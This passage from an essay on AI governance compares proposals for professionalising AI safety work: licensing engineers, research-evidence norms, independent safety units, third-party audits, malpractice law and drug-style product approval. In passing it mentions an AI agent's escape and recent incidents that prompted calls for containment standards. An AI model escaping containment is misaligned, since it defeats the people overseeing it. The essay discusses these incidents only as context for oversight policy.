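Large customers could make a register of assessors matter without a licensing law. If the National Health Service bought only diagnostic software that a registered assessor had approved, suppliers would need an assessor's approval and would lose the sale if she refused. The effect would be weaker for the most advanced general models, whose developers have many other customers and could forgo sales to British hospitals.

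### Written norms for safety research

Professionals need a shared standard before they can hold one another to it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers for signs of careful practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case results or attempts to break the method. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie did the checking alone. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%, but it is unlikely to be higher.

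The paper proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score a paper on each principle at one of three levels. For findings that are dangerous or commercially secret, the code has four levels of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes over dangerous information. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

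The code does not certify that any system is safe. Navaie compares it with the rules for clinical trials, which cannot cover every kind of patient but make it easier to challenge a claim that a treatment works. Journals and funders that adopted the code would gain power over which safety claims people accept, but not over whether a company releases a system. A company could also ignore the code in an internal assessment that no journal sees.

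Even so, written norms could help an employed researcher. If a manager asked her to leave the worst result out of a report, she could show him the rule of her field that forbids it. If OpenAI had agreed to the levels of disclosure beforehand, they might also have given both sides in its October dismissals an outside standard for what staff may share.

### Safety units that don't report to the people shipping

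Barkett and colleagues want to change the organization instead of the occupation. They would place the authority to stop a release outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship, and have safety units report their findings both inside and outside the company. Before a release, staff would also hold a "pre-mortem", in which they imagine that the system has failed badly and work out which decisions could have caused it.

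The paper also proposes that developers releasing a model in stages be required to have positive evidence of safety before each expansion, and that the people who can halt an expansion not report to those who want it. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1,000 customers, then 100,000, then everyone. If the next stage starts automatically each Monday unless somebody proves there is a problem, a safety unit with worrying but inconclusive results will repeatedly fail to stop it.

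The head of the safety unit would then have power over the timing of releases. But the company could abolish the unit unless a legislature required it, and the new reporting line might change little if the chief executive chose the unit's head. A committee of independent directors could instead appoint her and set her pay, as audit committees do for auditors. The committee would need to do the same for her staff. When Boeing moved its unit on the organization chart, members' old bosses still influenced their careers.

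The historical evidence is only suggestive. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They also acknowledge that changes at AI companies might reflect learning instead of declining standards. One way to tell is to check whether a change in a company's safety policy followed new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest decline. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would be a mixed case, since the company cited both competition and unreliable measurements.

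### Auditing the companies

Auditors could check a company's safety claims for people who can't see inside it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) considers a modest version, where an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the simplest form, a large accounting firm looks at documents such as organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place but postpones nothing if the result is bad. In the most thorough form, the accountants work with technical experts and examine the company's models and systems. The company publishes a summary and postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas.

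Such a review doesn't assess the quality of the framework, so a company can become more compliant just by relaxing a rule. Homewood and colleagues leave the framework's quality to a separate review. They also note that employees may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior managers, though fear may make them censor themselves. Reviewers can also leak secrets, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

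Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors see the inner workings of models, interview staff, and examine how a company makes safety decisions and uses AI internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. It calls for the leading companies to soon reach the second, at which auditors would rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

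To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would standardize audit terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American body that oversees financial auditors, could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Several coauthors work for organizations that already evaluate AI models, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are also among the few people who know how to do the work.

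New audit laws in California and Illinois have begun to turn outside auditing of AI developers from a company's promise into a legal duty, which a company can't cancel after an unwelcome report. But pollution audits in Gujarat were also compulsory, and they were mostly unreliable until researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. The value of an AI audit law will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, who pays them, and whether a company may still release a model after a bad report.

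Auditors who cannot block releases mainly influence what other people believe about a company, but that influence can be considerable. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits for government purchases, so a developer that refused an audit could lose government contracts.

### Which parts of a profession they supply

Set against the five parts of Freidson's model, the proposals compare as follows.

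| Proposal | Recognized knowledge | Jurisdiction | Labor-market shelter | Training away from the job | Ideology of good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineers | Mandatory standards | Building commercial AI | License | Degrees with required courses | Duty to the public |
| BCS register | Recognized skills | None without a law | Only if employers must use it | Ethics courses | Code of conduct |
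| Research norms | Standards of evidence | None | None | None | Scepticism toward safety claims |
| Independent safety unit | None | Halting releases, in one company | None | None | Respect for dissent |
| Accredited auditors | Audit standards | Audits, where law requires them | Accreditation | None yet | Independence from the client |

Only licensing would supply all five of Freidson's elements of professionalism, and even licensing might not supply the training. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so the expertise is concentrated inside the companies. A university can teach statistics and the history of Boeing, but its students will learn to test an unreleased model mostly from the company that made it. To be independent in Freidson's sense, a school would need access to recent models and enough computing power to study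 them, paid for by someone other than its students' future employers.

### No settled standard of care

In *AI Malpractice*, the law scholar Bryan Choi (2024) doubts that malpractice law suits AI yet. He recommends strict liability for now, which makes someone pay for the harm a system causes regardless of how careful they were. As the field matures, he would have courts apply the malpractice standard where experts can't agree and have to exercise discretion, and ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on basic standards.

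Sharma replies that missing standards are a reason to create a profession, because the profession would have to write them. Medicine has rules even though doctors use some drugs without knowing why they work. Some AI practices are already plainly wrong, such as her example of predicting the weather in La Paz from data collected in Mumbai.

This answers the claim that standards are impossible, but basing them on custom is still a problem. If every leading company tests its models for one week because its competitors do, one week is the custom, and the malpractice standard would protect engineers who follow it from lawsuits, even though it is the practice that most needs to change.

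The first standards could cover how to gather and report evidence honestly. Engineers could agree to keep every test result, report the worst ones, have a second team repeat the decisive tests, and record who disagreed with the conclusion. They could do all this without a theory of machine intelligence or agreement on how safe a model must be.

Strict liability for companies would work well alongside such rules, since managers who expect to pay for harm have more reason to listen to the person predicting it. But liability is limited, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains, because insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterward, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

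### Experts who disagree about the danger

In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with both men, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to existential danger from AI. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

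A profession whose members disagree this much can't give one answer on whether a model is safe to release. Malpractice law would make the problem worse in one way, because it protects a minority opinion that has responsible support. A company could therefore choose its signer from whichever school of thought suited its plans.

Experts disagree less on practical questions. An engineer who blames an AI agent's escape on sloppy engineering has as much reason to want a better test environment as one who fears extinction. Both could support the 400 scientists' proposal to keep the most advanced models off outside networks at first. Where experts still differ, a professional rule could require the minority's report to go to the decision-maker with the majority's, a safeguard Thiokol's engineers did not have.

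### Too few employers

In *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of licensing, "I'm not sure it's feasible today." A reader gave a good reason in the comments. Doctors and lawyers work in every town, in view of the public, and state boards can get to know them. AI developers are concentrated in a few places, may never meet the public, and often have reasons to keep their work secret.

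*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) argues that because a license belongs to the engineer, licensed engineers could leave a large company and show their credentials to investors in a new one. This is plausible for someone who builds scheduling software for clinics, but it does little for someone who judges the safety of the most capable models, because she needs such a model to work on. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, an amount no group of departing engineers could match.

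Audit firms and government agencies could provide the missing jobs. If the law required audits, an evaluator who fell out with a developer would have skills that other organizations needed, much as a Qualified Person does in the drug industry. But an audit firm that relied on two or three developers for its income might hesitate to hire someone whom one of them had just dismissed.

### Protection for incumbents

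Licensing has a mixed record. Sharma notes that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She concedes that a profession may lower its own standards, fail to enforce them, or keep newcomers out without good reason. Her safeguards include filling half the board with people who don't practice AI engineering, and using antitrust law against boards that restrict competition. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such boards can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them.

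In 2023 Sharma also argued that licensing companies or products would favor established developers, while licensing individuals would help new ones. That depends on how hard the license is to get. If it required a degree and several years of supervised work, most of the supervisors would be at the established companies.

A narrower license would do less damage. The law could require one only for the people who sign safety judgments on the most capable models, just as a drug company needs a Qualified Person but its other factory workers don't need that qualification. A student could then build an app without a license. But ordinary engineers, who may be the first to notice a problem, would gain no professional standing of their own.

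### Decisions that belong to the public

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues on democratic grounds that public institutions should license and test advanced AI, and have the power to stop it, instead of leaving the matter to "the self-judgment of a handful of business executives". The same objection applies to a few thousand engineers, who are also unelected.

Putting members of the public on a licensing board only partly answers this. Sharma cites an online consultation in which 56% of participants agreed that AI should prioritize marginalized communities, 25% disagreed and 18% were unsure. Three lay members could not represent all of them, and an engineer who promised to serve the public would still have to decide which part of the public to serve.

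A better answer is for evaluators to estimate the risk and for elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, to decide whether to accept it. Officials can decide well only if nobody has persuaded the evaluators to report a one in 500 chance of disaster as one in 5,000, and professional independence would protect the estimate from that kind of influence. The two roles can't be fully separated, since evaluators also use their values when they decide how to treat doubtful evidence. That is one more reason to publish how they reached their estimate.

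### Approving the product instead

Hinton wants a regulator to make the final decision. In Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he compares AI with new drugs, which companies can't sell until they convince the Food and Drug Administration that the drugs are safe. He estimates that this costs about $1 billion per drug and calls a similar process "the very least we should have for AI".

Product approval would give a regulator a clear decision, protected by law, with a default of "no". An AI company can't dismiss a regulator, so on these points product approval is stronger than any of the professional proposals. But it would give power to the state and supply none of Freidson's five parts, so a company's engineers would gain no control over their work.

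An AI regulator would also depend on the developer's engineers. Drug regulators rely largely on trials that the manufacturers run, and an AI regulator would need the developer's test results. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without seeing a worrying simulator result that Boeing had not shared. A regulator can demand complete records, but it may not know what is missing unless someone inside the company can safely tell it.

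Timing is another difficulty. Approval before a public release would come too late for a model that causes harm during training or internal tests. Developers also keep changing the model and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and an approval could go out of date just as fast.

European drug law addresses a similar problem by combining regulatory and professional control. A regulator approves the medicine, and a Qualified Person then certifies each batch. Under an AI law, a regulator could likewise decide whether a model may go on sale, while a named, licensed evaluator inside the company certifies that the test results sent to the regulator are complete. After approval, the evaluator would certify that each significant update stays within what the regulator approved.

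A regulator and a licensed evaluator would strengthen each other. The regulator could question the evaluator, who would know which tests had gone badly and could lose her license for hiding them. Her managers couldn't get around her refusal to certify, because the regulator would not accept an application without her certificate. If the company replaced her a week before the application was due, it would have to tell the regulator why.
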